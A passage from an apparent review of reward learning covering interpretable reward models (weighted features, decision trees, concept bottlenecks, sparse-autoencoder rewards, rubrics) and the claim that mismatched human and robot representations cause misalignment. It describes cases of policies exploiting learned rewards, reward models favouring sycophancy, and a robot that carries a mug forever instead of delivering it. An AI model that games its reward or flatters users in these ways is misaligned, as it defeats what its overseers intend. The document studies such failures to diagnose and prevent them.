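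Developers therefore have to optimise against the corrected reward and then measure quality and other likely cues in the results. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies and found none with all the evidence needed. Five lowered quality in at least one setting. One of these five, removing a direction, lowered quality for one of five reward models in the new tests. For twelve other remedies, the papers reported gains after optimisation but did not track other cues.

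### When a designer lists the cues

Hand-engineered rewards can also be exploited. The length penalty is hand-written, and optimising it produced a chatbot nobody wanted. Tien and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, who built environments to examine how agents exploit hand-engineered rewards. Listing features also does not separate cues that always occur together. The coffee robot in the first example had two named features, and most of the credit still went to the wrong one.

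The engineer can see the weight of 2 on turning and set it to zero, but a reward over camera images has no such weight to change. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives an example from language models, a reward that scores replies on a written list of behaviours, with one coefficient for each. The researchers fitted it to the preferences of Gemma, a Google language model that was following Anthropic's written principles for its Claude chatbot. Those principles discourage sycophancy, yet the fitted coefficient on sycophancy was positive. Because sycophancy was on the list, the researchers could replace its coefficient with a penalty. The stronger the penalty, the less the ratings of a text depended on whether the user claimed to like it. They also fitted a version that did not allow positive coefficients on undesirable behaviours or negative ones on desirable behaviours.

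The same approach would have caught only some of the robot failures. Tien's networks received a list of named inputs that rightly included the spoon's position relative to the mouth. The feeding robot failed because the network had to learn how to turn that input into a reward, whereas an engineer would have written the formula for distance. In the scratching task, performance improved sharply when the researchers added one feature recording whether the robot had made a proper scratching motion. The network already had all the information needed to compute that feature, but it had not learned to do so even from 52,326 comparisons.

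## Whether a reward can be both readable and expressive

People want several things from a readable reward, and a design can provide some without the others. A reader may want to predict the score of a new situation, find a fault before a policy exploits it, or correct the fault without changing anything else. She may also want to argue about the reward with someone, such as a robot's owner who thinks it penalizes tilt too heavily.

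When a reward is a weighted sum of a few named features, a path's score is easy to predict. If the coffee robot loses 5 points per metre near the laptop and 0.15 points per degree of tilt, a path with 0.2 metres near the laptop and 10 degrees of tilt scores −2.5. The robot's behaviour can still be hard to predict. Someone who knew that turning earned points might not guess that the robot would circle above the laptop.

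The other uses of a readable reward depend more on its list of features. A reader can spot a strange weight on a listed feature, but she can detect a missing feature only indirectly, if at all, for example through an odd preference for long paths. She can correct a fault by changing one weight, but she must then retrain the policy and check what else changed. She can debate a weight with someone else only if they both mean the same thing by the feature's name.

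### Why weights can mislead

Suppose the learner knows each path's clearance, which is the shortest distance between the mug and the laptop, and its extra length compared with the straight path. Both are in units of 10 centimetres. On this desk, each additional unit of clearance adds exactly one unit of extra length. The user prefers wider detours.

| Path | Clearance | Extra length | Reward A: 3 × clearance − 2 × extra length | Reward B: −2 × clearance + 3 × extra length |
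|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow detour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wide detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Laptop moved aside, straight path | 2 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Laptop moved aside, curve over it | 0 | 2 | −4 | 6 |

The data contain only the first three paths, and the two rewards score them identically. Reward A describes a user who protects her laptop and dislikes wasted movement, while reward B describes one who likes long paths and wants the mug near the laptop. Once the laptop moves, the best path under reward B carries the coffee over it.

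Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these data equally well. A penalty on the squared weights would select 0.5 and 0.5, which gives the last two paths the same score. Data from varied desks would determine each weight. Without such data, a learner that keeps a distribution over weights, such as Bayesian REX, could at least show that the data determine only their sum.

The size of a weight can also mislead, because it depends on the feature's units. With weights of −5 per metre and −0.15 per degree, moving 0.6 metres near the laptop and tilting by 20 degrees each lower the reward by 3, even though the first weight looks much more important. To compare two features, a reader has to multiply each weight by how much its feature varies in practice.

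Some apparent preferences have no effect on behaviour. For example, a designer could add potential shaping, with Φ equal to three times the distance from the laptop. The reward function would then seem to reward the arm for moving away from the laptop and penalise it for coming back, but the best policies would be the same. To learn what the user cares about, a reader therefore has to work out which parts of the reward would change behaviour in some environment.

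### Rewards short enough to write down

One way to make a reward readable is to keep it short. In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) extended the automatic selection of squares and products to products of up to three state variables. They also improved the estimate of a path's probability by taking into account that each state leads to the next. For HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with 17 state variables, the method kept 12 of 1,139 candidate terms.

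The researchers trained policies on the learned rewards and scored them with each task's true reward. The table compares the policies' scores with those of AIRL, which trains a neural reward against a policy, as the Shanghai taxi study did.

| Task | Terms kept | State variables only | Selected terms | AIRL (609 parameters) | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10 | 1,222 | 2,110 | 1,289 | 2,901 |
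| Walker2d | 16 | 1,157 | 3,108 | 1,856 | 4,242 |
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 4,923 | 5,514 | 5,264 | 6,806 |
| Ant | 20 | 1,681 | 2,236 | −1,189 | 1,970 |

The short rewards beat the neural ones on every task, though they fell well short of the expert on three. On Ant, the scores varied so much between runs that the lead over the expert means little. A network could in principle represent any of these short formulas, so the result shows what each method learned from 100 to 150 demonstrations. The tasks also suit short formulas, since their true rewards consist mainly of a bonus for forward movement and a penalty for effort. The demonstrations came from trained policies, and the experiments did not include human demonstrations, real robots or camera images.

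The largest term in the HalfCheetah formula is 1.59·s₈, where s₈ is forward speed. Doubling the coefficient on speed raised the runner's average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the speed to 0.09, so a reader can find this preference and change it. Other terms are harder to read, even though the whole formula fits on two lines. Baimukashev's group, who derived it, interpret the negative coefficients on s₂ and s₁₆ as penalties on joint movement, like the effort penalty in the true reward. But both variables appear only in products, such as −0.06·s₁₆·s₈. When s₁₆ is negative and the runner is moving forward, that term increases the reward.

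A decision tree is another compact form. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and gives a fixed reward at the end of each branch. For the user who minds only a full mug over her laptop, the tree tests whether the path passes over the laptop and, if so, whether the mug is full. These two tests express a preference that no weighted sum of "near" and "full" can. Gradual preferences need more branches. If the penalty grows smoothly from 0 to 5 points as the mug approaches the laptop, a tree needs ten branches to stay within 0.25 of it everywhere.

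*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) describes learning such trees from comparisons in four environments. Some attempts failed because of misleading correlations in fixed data, and others because the method settled on a reward too early, while the agent was still learning. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) found trees "broadly competitive with neural networks" on harder tasks with many state variables, and robust to limited or corrupted data. However, a tree is only as readable as the features it tests, and a test of one pixel's brightness would not help a reader understand the reward.

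### Named attributes with learned scores

A chatbot's reply has no physical quantities, such as speed or tilt, to put in a reward formula, so people have to define the features. *HelpSteer* (2023) introduced 37,000 conversations with ratings of each reply for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. A reward model trained on such ratings gives one score per attribute, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. A developer who wants shorter replies can lower the weight on verbosity without collecting new comparisons.

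Concept-bottleneck reward models use a similar structure. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, write the reward of a reply y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = w(x)·c(x, y)

where c contains scores for ten concepts, such as correctness, safety and readability, and w contains the weights. The reward depends on the reply only through these ten scores, hence the word "bottleneck". A second network computes the weights from the prompt, so verbosity can count against a one-line answer and in favour of an essay. This makes the reward more expressive, but the reader no longer has a single list of weights to inspect.

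Labelling every concept is expensive, so Laguna's group chose which labels to collect. Their best rule selects labels on which plausible versions of the model disagree. If two versions give probabilities of 95 and 5 per cent that reply A is the more truthful, the label would provide about 0.7 bits of information about which version is right. If both give 50 per cent, it would provide none. Under this rule, the accuracy of the concept scores rose faster than with random labelling, while accuracy at predicting preferences stayed about the same. The study compared ways of choosing labels, so it did not measure how much the bottleneck itself reduces accuracy at predicting preferences.

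Benchmark results give a rough idea of how much performance is lost by making a reward readable. ArmoRM is a reward model that combines several named scores using weights that depend on the prompt. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists its score on RewardBench 2 as 66.5, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2, a single-score model of the same size. ArmoRM did better on mathematics (66.1 against 60.1) and slightly better on precise instructions. The two models learned from different data, so the overall gap may have little to do with the named scores.

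A score may not measure what it is named for, because it comes from a learned network that can pick up the wrong cues. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested this on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scores both correctness and verbosity. Ideally, a right answer gets a higher correctness score than a wrong one, however long either is. The model's scores met this standard in simpler domains, but in mathematics and code the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so the name "correctness" was misleading there.

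Training can also change what a named score measures. Laguna's group train the concept scores both to match the concept labels and to predict which reply the rater prefers. The second goal rewards the network for adding information to the scores that predicts preferences but is unrelated to the concepts. If raters like bullet points and no concept covers them, giving replies with bullet points a slightly higher "coherence" score would improve the predictions. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) recommends training attribute scores together with a single overall score, because learning from comparisons makes the attribute scores less sensitive to style. This joint training presumably also shifts the "correctness" score towards whatever raters preferred overall.

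### Naming features after training

Sparse autoencoders reverse the order, learning the features first and leaving researchers to name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. It is trained to rebuild the original hidden state from that list. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable idea.

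Zhang's group used one to build a reward model called SARM.

1. They ran 50 million text sequences through a Llama-3 language model and trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states at the ends of sentences, halfway up the network. For the larger model, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at a time.
2. They discarded the later layers, froze the autoencoder and attached one reward weight per feature. They then trained these weights and the earlier layers on about 80,000 comparisons.
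3. They gave GPT-4o texts that activated each feature and asked it to describe what the texts had in common.

The reward is a weighted sum of the active features, so every point comes from some feature. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, more than any other model in Zhang's table, including some several times its size. The smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2. When the researchers replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the largest version's score fell to 68.4, so the learned features helped. But they did not report a score for the same shortened network with an ordinary linear head on its hidden state, which would have directly measured how much the sparse features lower the score.

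The feature descriptions are less reliable than the scores. GPT-4o linked feature 60427, which has a positive weight, to ethical considerations, but one of the texts that activate it is a stock closing line inviting further questions. An engineer who raised the weight on "ethics" might also reward polite sign-offs. Feature 13950, labelled derogatory and offensive, activates on a mild joke set in a bar and on advice about living frugally under an alias. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses a stricter check, in which a language model writes a description and then has to predict which new texts will activate the feature.

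Zhang's group also tested whether they could edit the reward. They multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety by a constant. Rewards for good answers to safety prompts rose clearly, while rewards for all other replies barely changed. The test measured only rewards, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on the edited reward would behave.

Other methods apply sparse autoencoders to existing models. *SteerRM* (2026) finds and suppresses features that respond to formatting, without retraining the model, and *SAFER* (2025) uses safety features to examine a reward model and its training data. *SparseRM* (2025) fits a small reward head to selected features of a language model. On questions about truthfulness, four of its ten most prominent features concerned whether a statement was correct.

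Reading an existing reward model this way usually leaves part of the reward unexplained. The model computes its score from the final hidden state, which is also the starting point for *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models. The autoencoder rebuilds that state only approximately, and the part it misses also affects the reward. If a reply scores 5 points and the rebuilt state accounts for 3, the features don't explain the other 2. SARM avoids this because it computes the reward from the features themselves.

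### Rubrics scored by a language model

A rubric is a written list of criteria, which a language model can use to grade a reply. In *From Constitutions to Control*, which supplied the earlier example of a positive weight on sycophancy, the researchers used a language model to turn Anthropic's principles for Claude into a rubric of 329 items. Each item covers one behaviour, and a higher score always means more of it, so overly harsh and overly soft feedback have separate items. Only 89 items varied enough across the test replies, or mattered enough to the experiments, to receive a weight.

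The resulting reward often ranked replies much as neural reward models did. On prompts that set helpfulness against harm, the rewards fitted to two of the three language models agreed with neural reward models about as closely as the neural reward models agreed with one another. For the third language model, the rank correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was lower in the other tests. *From Constitutions to Control* cautions that closer agreement is not always better, because neural reward models have biases too.

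In one experiment, the limited expressiveness of rubric rewards was an advantage. Researchers reversed a growing share of comparisons between job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. Chatbots trained with neural rewards became more stereotyped as the share rose, and the effect spread to film recommendations. Chatbots trained with rubric rewards barely changed. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of gender, but none that records which gender benefits, so its weights could not directly express the stereotype.

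The item for sycophancy had to be revised because it initially scored things like praise, which a reply may contain for good reasons. In the revised version, the grader gets a fresh reply to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the judgment changes. Even the strongest penalty did not remove sycophancy completely, which the researchers attribute partly to grading errors.

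Rubrics can also be specific to a prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes a list of 7 to 20 items for each question, with labels such as "Essential" and "Pitfall". One version of the reward adds up the items, weighted by importance. The other gives a judge the whole list and takes a single overall score. According to Scale AI, the single-score version did best, reaching 0.319 on a medical benchmark, against 0.249 for a reward based on a simple rating scale. People can still read the criteria in that version, but they can't see how the judge weighs them.

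Adding up points can discard information too. If three criteria are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, a reply that meets only the first scores the same as one that meets only the other two. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the criteria as signs of a shared underlying quality, as some exam-scoring methods do. Across four benchmarks, this method scored 1.7 points higher than a standard training method.

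Training on a rubric tends to improve the easy criteria first. *Autorubric* (2026) reports training a small language model on rubric scores for instruction-following prompts. The model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and still failed some about content and facts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria that a program can check against a known answer from those that need a language model's judgment. The first kind has a fixed meaning, while the meaning of the second depends on wording. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists ambiguous wording among the factors that affect how well training works.

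### What the trade-off costs now

A developer can avoid the trade-off by leaving the reward model unchanged and building a separate, readable description of it. At OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, 2026) train a system to write rubrics that reproduce a reward model's judgments. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (*RATE*, 2024) measure how much a reward model responds to one attribute, such as sentiment. A language model rewrites each reply to change the attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. Comparing the reward model's scores for the two rewrites cancels much of the effect of rewriting itself. Such methods help find faults, but an engineer can't fix a reward model by editing a description of it.

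With unlimited data and perfect training, a reward restricted to named features can't predict people's choices better than an unrestricted one, which could learn the same function. The restricted reward will do worse whenever those choices depend on something its features leave out. With limited or biased data, the restriction can help, as it did in the HalfCheetah and hiring experiments.

The loss in accuracy appears to have shrunk since the early weighted sums, though few studies measure it cleanly. The amount of computation has grown. The rubric study needed about 2.35 million item grades for one of its three language models, whereas a linear head on a hidden state needs only a few thousand multiplications per reply. Nobody can predict a score by hand from 89 weights, let alone 65,536. The newer designs mostly help readers find and correct faults, and only where the feature names are accurate.

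A clean test would train the same network on the same comparisons with and without the named features, then train chatbots on both rewards. The hiring experiment comes close, although its neural rewards learned from twice as many hiring comparisons as its rubric rewards. Its result also depended on which preference the researchers planted. If they had planted one that people wanted but the rubric didn't cover, the neural reward would probably have done better.

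## The argument that mismatched representations are the root problem

In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues argue that many failures in robot learning share one cause, which is that the robot describes situations differently from the person who teaches it. They call aligning the two descriptions "the foundational problem". Their examples come from more than 100 robotics papers, but the reasoning also applies to learners without bodies. The same cause could explain faults that look unrelated, such as a forgotten laptop feature, a reward for spinning joints and a "correctness" score that fails to separate right answers from wrong ones.

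### The argument step by step

Neither the user nor the robot perceives the whole state of the desk. She sees and hears it, while the robot receives joint angles and camera images. Let φ_H be the function that maps her observations to the few things she considers, and let φ_R be the robot's feature map. The argument has five steps.

1. A person judges behaviour through her own representation. Her reward is a function of φ_H, and so are the demonstrations and comparisons she gives.
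2. The learner fits a reward to φ_R. It therefore treats her choices as if she had made them by looking at φ_R.
3. Where φ_R and φ_H differ, the learner may infer the wrong reward, and a policy that optimises this reward will do the wrong thing.
4. Nothing makes the two agree by default. A designer cannot list everything a person might care about, and a network that finds its own features needs more varied human data than anyone can afford to collect.
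5. Researchers should therefore align φ_R with φ_H explicitly, as well as teaching the task.

*Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, an earlier paper by Bobu and Peng, proposed that a person first teach the robot a representation, which the robot then uses to learn the task. Demonstrations show a robot how to do a task, but they convey only indirectly what matters while doing it. A feature trace, like those in FERL, directly conveys one part of the representation.

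### Four requirements and four kinds of representation

Bobu and colleagues list four requirements for a representation. It should capture everything relevant to the task, so that it can express the person's true reward. It should leave out everything else, because irrelevant inputs can become spurious features. People should be able to teach it with little time and effort, and to understand it. Bobu and colleagues combine the first three requirements into a formula for scoring agreement between the robot's representation and the person's. They expect the fourth to follow with almost no extra work once the robot can translate its features into the person's.

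They then compare four kinds of representation. Raw observations are the identity map. A feature set is a list of separately defined quantities, written by an engineer or taught by a user. An embedding is a short list of numbers that a network learns jointly, so no single number has to mean anything. A graph stores objects and the relations between them, such as "mug" and "table" joined by "on top of". The table summarizes their comparison and separates embeddings learned with human supervision from those learned without it.

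| Representation | Captures what matters | Leaves out the rest | Easy to recover from human input | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Yes, if the sensors record it | No | No, the space is too large | No |
| Feature set | Only what someone lists or teaches | Grows by one number per feature | Yes if complete and short, hard if something is missing | Yes |
| Embedding, no human supervision | May separate the wrong things | Small by design | Only if it separated the right things | Perhaps, to the designer |
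| Embedding, human supervision | More likely to | Small by design | Only if it contains the relevant information | Perhaps, to the designer |
| Graph | May lack information | Links can grow with the square of the number of objects | Yes if complete and small, hard if something is missing | Yes |

Bobu and colleagues conclude that better structure improves alignment and performance but always requires more human effort. With raw observations, people must collect more task data. With feature sets and graphs, they must build and extend the structure. With embeddings, the designer must invent proxy tasks, such as predicting the next camera image, whose only purpose is to shape the features.

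This conclusion rests on few measurements, none of them on graphs. In one cited study, embeddings that combined human task data with proxy tasks agreed with people up to 60 per cent better than raw observations did. In the FERL study, features taught by experts had about a third of the error of raw inputs. In a third study, on a simulated robot arm, embeddings with enough human supervision beat raw observations, while those with too little did badly. Embeddings with no supervision did no better than raw observations on the arm, although they did better in a simpler grid world.

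These results support the claim that correct structure helps and wrong structure hurts. They do not show that human effort is unavoidable, and whether it is depends partly on whose effort counts. A pretrained language model requires no effort from the user who adapts it, although many people wrote its training text. Some researchers expect larger models to align by themselves, which Bobu and colleagues would have to deny.

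### People simplify differently for each task

φ_R can be aligned with φ_H only if φ_H exists. Bobu and colleagues cite evidence from psychology that people concentrate on what matters for a task and ignore the rest. Other work agrees, but also makes φ_H harder to identify. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho and Abel (2021) criticise standard accounts of planning for treating a person's representation of a task as fixed. In their model, a person forms a simplified version of the problem, called a construal, and plans within it. For example, a walker might treat a cluster of obstacles as one solid block because the details take effort to keep in mind.

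The construal may even change during a single task. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose that people build their construal while they imagine what will happen next. The imagined path guides where they look, and they add an object when they see that it could matter. Their model makes useful predictions while storing only a small subset of the objects in a scene.

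On this account, the coffee robot's user may not have the laptop in mind until the mug moves towards it. The robot could cope by keeping every feature she might use and treating φ_H as a changing selection from them. For several users, Bobu and colleagues similarly suggest aligning the robot with the union of their representations, with each person separately, or with both in turn. However, the union grows quickly. If three users each care about two shared features and two that only they use, it contains eight features, and each user's demonstrations have to rule out the four she doesn't use. So people do judge through their own representations, but those representations change, and a robot has to track the changes to match them.

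### Misreading a person who overlooks something

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a learner misreads people's preferences when it represents the world differently than they do. In its example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through a building, and she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. A learner that represents the building as open, and models her as doing the same, wrongly infers that she prefers fast food.

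The researchers simulated this with small mazes. Each had walls with a few lighter squares, called notches, that a walker could pass through. A demonstrator who overlooked the notches reached her preferred pink goal in only one of three mazes and settled for the yellow goal in the other two. A standard IRL learner confidently and wrongly inferred that she preferred yellow. A second learner considered her possible rewards and mental maps of the maze jointly, and correctly inferred that she preferred pink.

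A made-up example shows why the second approach works. Suppose people choose the shop they prefer, among those they believe they can reach, 95 per cent of the time. Alice passes up a courtyard bakery twice and chooses a bakery on an open street once. The learner starts out thinking she is as likely to prefer bakeries as not. If it assumes she knows every way in, it gives a 5 per cent probability that she prefers bakeries. If it instead starts with an even chance that she overlooks unlocked buildings, that probability is about 90 per cent, because a bakery lover who overlooks the way in explains all three choices.

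Rane and colleagues then showed the simulated paths to 100 people. In the hard case, 70 per cent correctly identified the preferred goal, and at least 98 per cent did so in each of the other three. Their answers had a correlation of 0.97 with the second learner's and 0.76 with the first's, but each correlation rests on only four scenarios. The instructions told participants that walkers might overlook notches and always went to their preferred goal if they thought it accessible, so the study shows that people can use this reasoning when someone points it out.

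The same paper bounds the return a learner can lose by ignoring the person's construal. The bound is γR_max/(1−γ)² times the largest difference between the real map and the person's, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. If γ is 0.9 and the person mistakes a notch for a wall, the bound is 180·R_max. The returns of any two policies can differ by at most 20·R_max, so the bound is of little use in this case, and the simulation is better evidence.

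The learner that failed had the complete and correct map. That map included everything relevant, since ignoring its notches gives Alice's map. The learner failed because it assumed that she used all of it. Copying her map would not be enough either, because a robot that also overlooked the unlocked building could never show her the way to the bakery. The robot needs her representation to interpret her choices and a fuller one to act on them. Bobu and colleagues allow for this when they describe a robot that knows more than its user and teaches her what she has missed.

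### A severe failure with no feature missing

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example of a learner that is unsafe even though its representation leaves nothing out, so mismatch is not the root of every failure. The example has three states, which we can illustrate with the coffee robot as waiting for an order, carrying a mug and handing it over. Waiting earns nothing, carrying loses 1 point, and handing over the mug earns M points. An order arrives with probability ε at each step. While carrying, the robot can hand over the mug or keep carrying it, and after handing it over it goes back to waiting.

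Let ε be 0.1 and M be 13. For each order, a robot that delivers every order spends an average of ten steps waiting, one carrying and one handing over. It earns 12 points in an average of 12 steps, or 1 point per step. A robot that carries a mug forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

A person watching the robot likes to see it carrying a mug because a delivery is close. Carrying is worth 10 points more to her than waiting, since it saves an average wait of ten steps and an average step earns 1 point. Handing over the mug is worth 12 points, the 13-point reward minus the 1 point an average step earns. These numbers are the states' values, which include expected future rewards.

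The learner has her compare single steps from the same state, such as continuing to wait or receiving an order. She chooses by value, but the standard method for learning from comparisons, which Christiano's group used, assumes that she chooses by reward alone.

| State | True reward | Value to the person | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrying | −1 | 10 | 10 |
| Handing over | 13 | 12 | 12 |

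Under the learned reward, delivering every order earns 22 points in 12 steps, or about 1.8 per step, while carrying the mug forever earns 10 per step, so the trained robot never hands over a coffee. When ε is 0.1, Marklund and colleagues' proof applies to every M above about 1.1.

A learned reward that only partly confuses means and ends can cause this problem. If it is four parts true reward to one part value, carrying forever still scores higher than delivering, at 1.20 points per step to 1.17. If a delivery is worth 1,000 points and the average wait is 100 steps, just over 1 per cent of value in the mixture is enough. The danger is greatest when the goal has a high reward but the robot can rarely return to it, and when the step before the goal is easy to repeat.

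The learner in this example sees every state. It has a separate adjustable reward for each, the comparisons connect all of them, and the proof assumes unlimited data. With one yes-or-no feature per state, any other feature of the state is a weighted sum of these three features, so the learner can recover the person's representation exactly. The failure comes entirely from the wrong assumption about how the person chooses. A poorer representation would have helped. If the only feature were "handing over", the learner would give it a positive weight and the robot would deliver every order, without learning that carrying has negative reward.

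Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about small mixtures covers only this example, and that rewards learned in practice are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. Comparisons of longer clips would produce a blend instead of the value itself. They cite a similar failure in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. That agent's reward came from a neural network, so its features may also have been at fault, which makes the two causes harder to separate than in the three-state proof.

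### Other errors that are sufficient on their own

People also depart from noisy rationality in other ways. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that irrationality sometimes hindered and sometimes helped a learner that knew how the person was irrational. Assuming noisy rationality regardless did harm that was much larger than the differences among the kinds of irrationality. In one grid, a person who looked at most four steps ahead went to a poor reward because she could not see a better one. A learner that assumed she had seen both concluded that the poor reward must be nearly as good as the better one.

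Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the assumed model of human behaviour has to be. They first showed that in any task with continuous actions, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state, and the inferred reward can still be very far from the true one. The construction is artificial, however, because it alters the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data.

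Their second result is more hopeful. It requires that people respond to rewards in a regular way, so that making chocolate more rewarding never leads someone who already prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. The average squared error in the reward's parameters is then at most

(2/c) · D

where D measures how much the person's real behaviour differs from the assumed model in the states she visits, and c measures how sharply the probability of her actions changes with the parameters. Halving D halves the limit. In grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including a test with real human demonstrations, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that breaks the regularity condition, so the limit doesn't always apply. Both theorems assume that the learner's parameters can express the true reward, so neither depends on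 a missing feature.

Uneven attention can also mislead a learner that has every relevant feature. Merker and colleagues found this even though they reminded participants of all four goals before each condition.

A person's answers may also change from one day to the next. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a study that asked people in ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating the same questions and changing only the order of presentation. The researchers identify unstable answers as a possible cause of misalignment between people and systems trained on their judgments. If a person's preference itself changes, the learner has no single reward to recover, even if it shares her concepts.

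These causes are hard to tell apart in practice. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a way to distinguish a missing feature from a badly learned one, tested on a simulated arm. The robot repairs a badly learned feature with artificially varied data and asks the person for new data about a missing one. Distinguishing either from human error remains difficult, especially when the robot has only a few pushes to go on.

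### A necessary condition

A defender of the argument can reply that several of these rival explanations are themselves mismatches. The short-sighted person has a smaller picture of the grid than the learner assumes, and Alice's picture of the city lacks an open door. In both cases, the learner goes wrong because it doesn't know what the person has in mind. A defender could also say that a good representation makes the remaining errors easier to correct. If the coffee robot's reward had a weight of 10 on a feature named "carrying a mug", the user could object that carrying the mug was not the goal.

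This reply works well for Alice and the short-sighted person but less well for the robot that never delivers. In that case, the person and the learner describe the three states identically and differ only on whether her choices express reward or value. A defender could widen "representation" to include her expectations about the future and the way she turns them into choices, but then every error in reward learning would be a representation error by definition, and the claim would no longer help a researcher decide what to fix. The appeal to a readable weight also depends on the user noticing the weight and understanding the difference between a means and an end.

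Much of the argument still holds if mismatch is only one cause among several. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) defend a claim of this kind, that people and AI systems have to align their concepts before they can align their values. The strongest support for it is that a readout can't recover what the feature map discards, however much data the learner has and however good its model of human choice. The learner therefore has to distinguish any situations that the person scores differently, at least among those it will meet.

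That condition is weaker than full alignment, which must meet all four requirements. A network that takes camera images as input can satisfy it with a representation of the desk that no person would recognise. One adequate representation can still be better than another because it leaves out irrelevant features, saves the user's time or makes the result explainable. The earlier comparisons of FERL and RAPL with direct reward networks suggest that the saving in human data can be large. But this doesn't show that most failures in reward learning begin with the representation. Calling it the root problem would require evidence of how often each cause leads to real failures, and none of these studies counts that.

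## Measuring agreement between human concepts and learned representations

Testing the claim that mismatched representations cause failures requires some way to measure the mismatch. Bobu and colleagues propose a score that combines three of their four requirements:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σₛ ‖Fᵀφ_R(s) − φ_H(s)‖² − λ·dim(φ_R)

Here φ_R(s) and φ_H(s) are the robot's and the person's descriptions of state s, each a list of numbers. F is a table of weights that turns the robot's list into an estimate of the person's. The recovery error is the sum, over all states, of the squared differences between the estimate and the person's actual numbers, using the F that makes this sum smallest. The last term subtracts λ for every number in the robot's list. Higher scores mean closer agreement.

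Bobu and colleagues restrict F to weighted sums because they want the person's representation to be easy to recover, and a more flexible function would need many labels from her. They penalise long lists of features to keep out irrelevant ones.

### The score on four states

Suppose the coffee robot's user considers two yes-or-no features. The distance feature d is 1 when the mug is near the laptop, and the tilt feature t is 1 when the cup is tilted. This gives four states. The robot might use one of four representations:

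- **(d+t, d−t).** Half the sum of the two numbers is d, and half their difference is t, so the error is 0.
- **(d, 1).** The first number gives d exactly. Nothing in the list depends on t, so the best guess for t is 0.5 in every state. Each guess is wrong by 0.5, and the four squared gaps of 0.25 add up to 1.
- **A 100-number encoder.** Two of its numbers are d and t, so the error is 0.
- **The single number d+2t.** It takes a different value in each state (0, 1, 2 or 3), so it loses no information. But no multiple of it equals d or t, and the smallest possible error is 15/14, or about 1.07.

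| Representation | Recovery error | Score with λ = 0.0001 | Score with λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (d+t, d−t) | 0 | −0.0002 | −0.04 |
| 100-number encoder | 0 | −0.01 | −2.00 |
| (d, 1) | 1 | −1.0002 | −1.04 |
| d+2t | 1.07 | −1.07 | −1.09 |

The encoder scores better than (d, 1) only if 100λ is less than 1 + 2λ, so λ must be below 1/98. Bobu and colleagues used 0.0001 when they applied the score to data from two earlier studies, but they leave the choice of λ to the designer. The threshold also depends on how the designer sets up the test. Because the error is a sum over states, counting each state twice raises the threshold to 1/49. Recording tilt as 0 or 20 degrees instead of 0 or 1 raises it to about 4.

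In the bottom two rows, which allow only weighted sums, d+2t scores below a representation with no information about tilt. That ranking is reasonable if the reward will also be a weighted sum, since no multiple of d+2t can penalise the laptop alone. It is misleading if the readout is a neural network, which could use d+2t to tell all four states apart.

When the recovery error is zero, the robot can express any weighted sum of the person's features, because w·φ_H equals (Fw)·φ_R. The robot's own features may still be hard to interpret. In the top row, neither number represents distance or tilt, so an engineer could not set the penalty on tilt by changing a single weight.

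A larger difficulty is that nobody can write down φ_H, the human features, for a real person. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no practical way to solve their formula. In their calculations, the human features came from formulas chosen by researchers.

### Similarity judgments and probes

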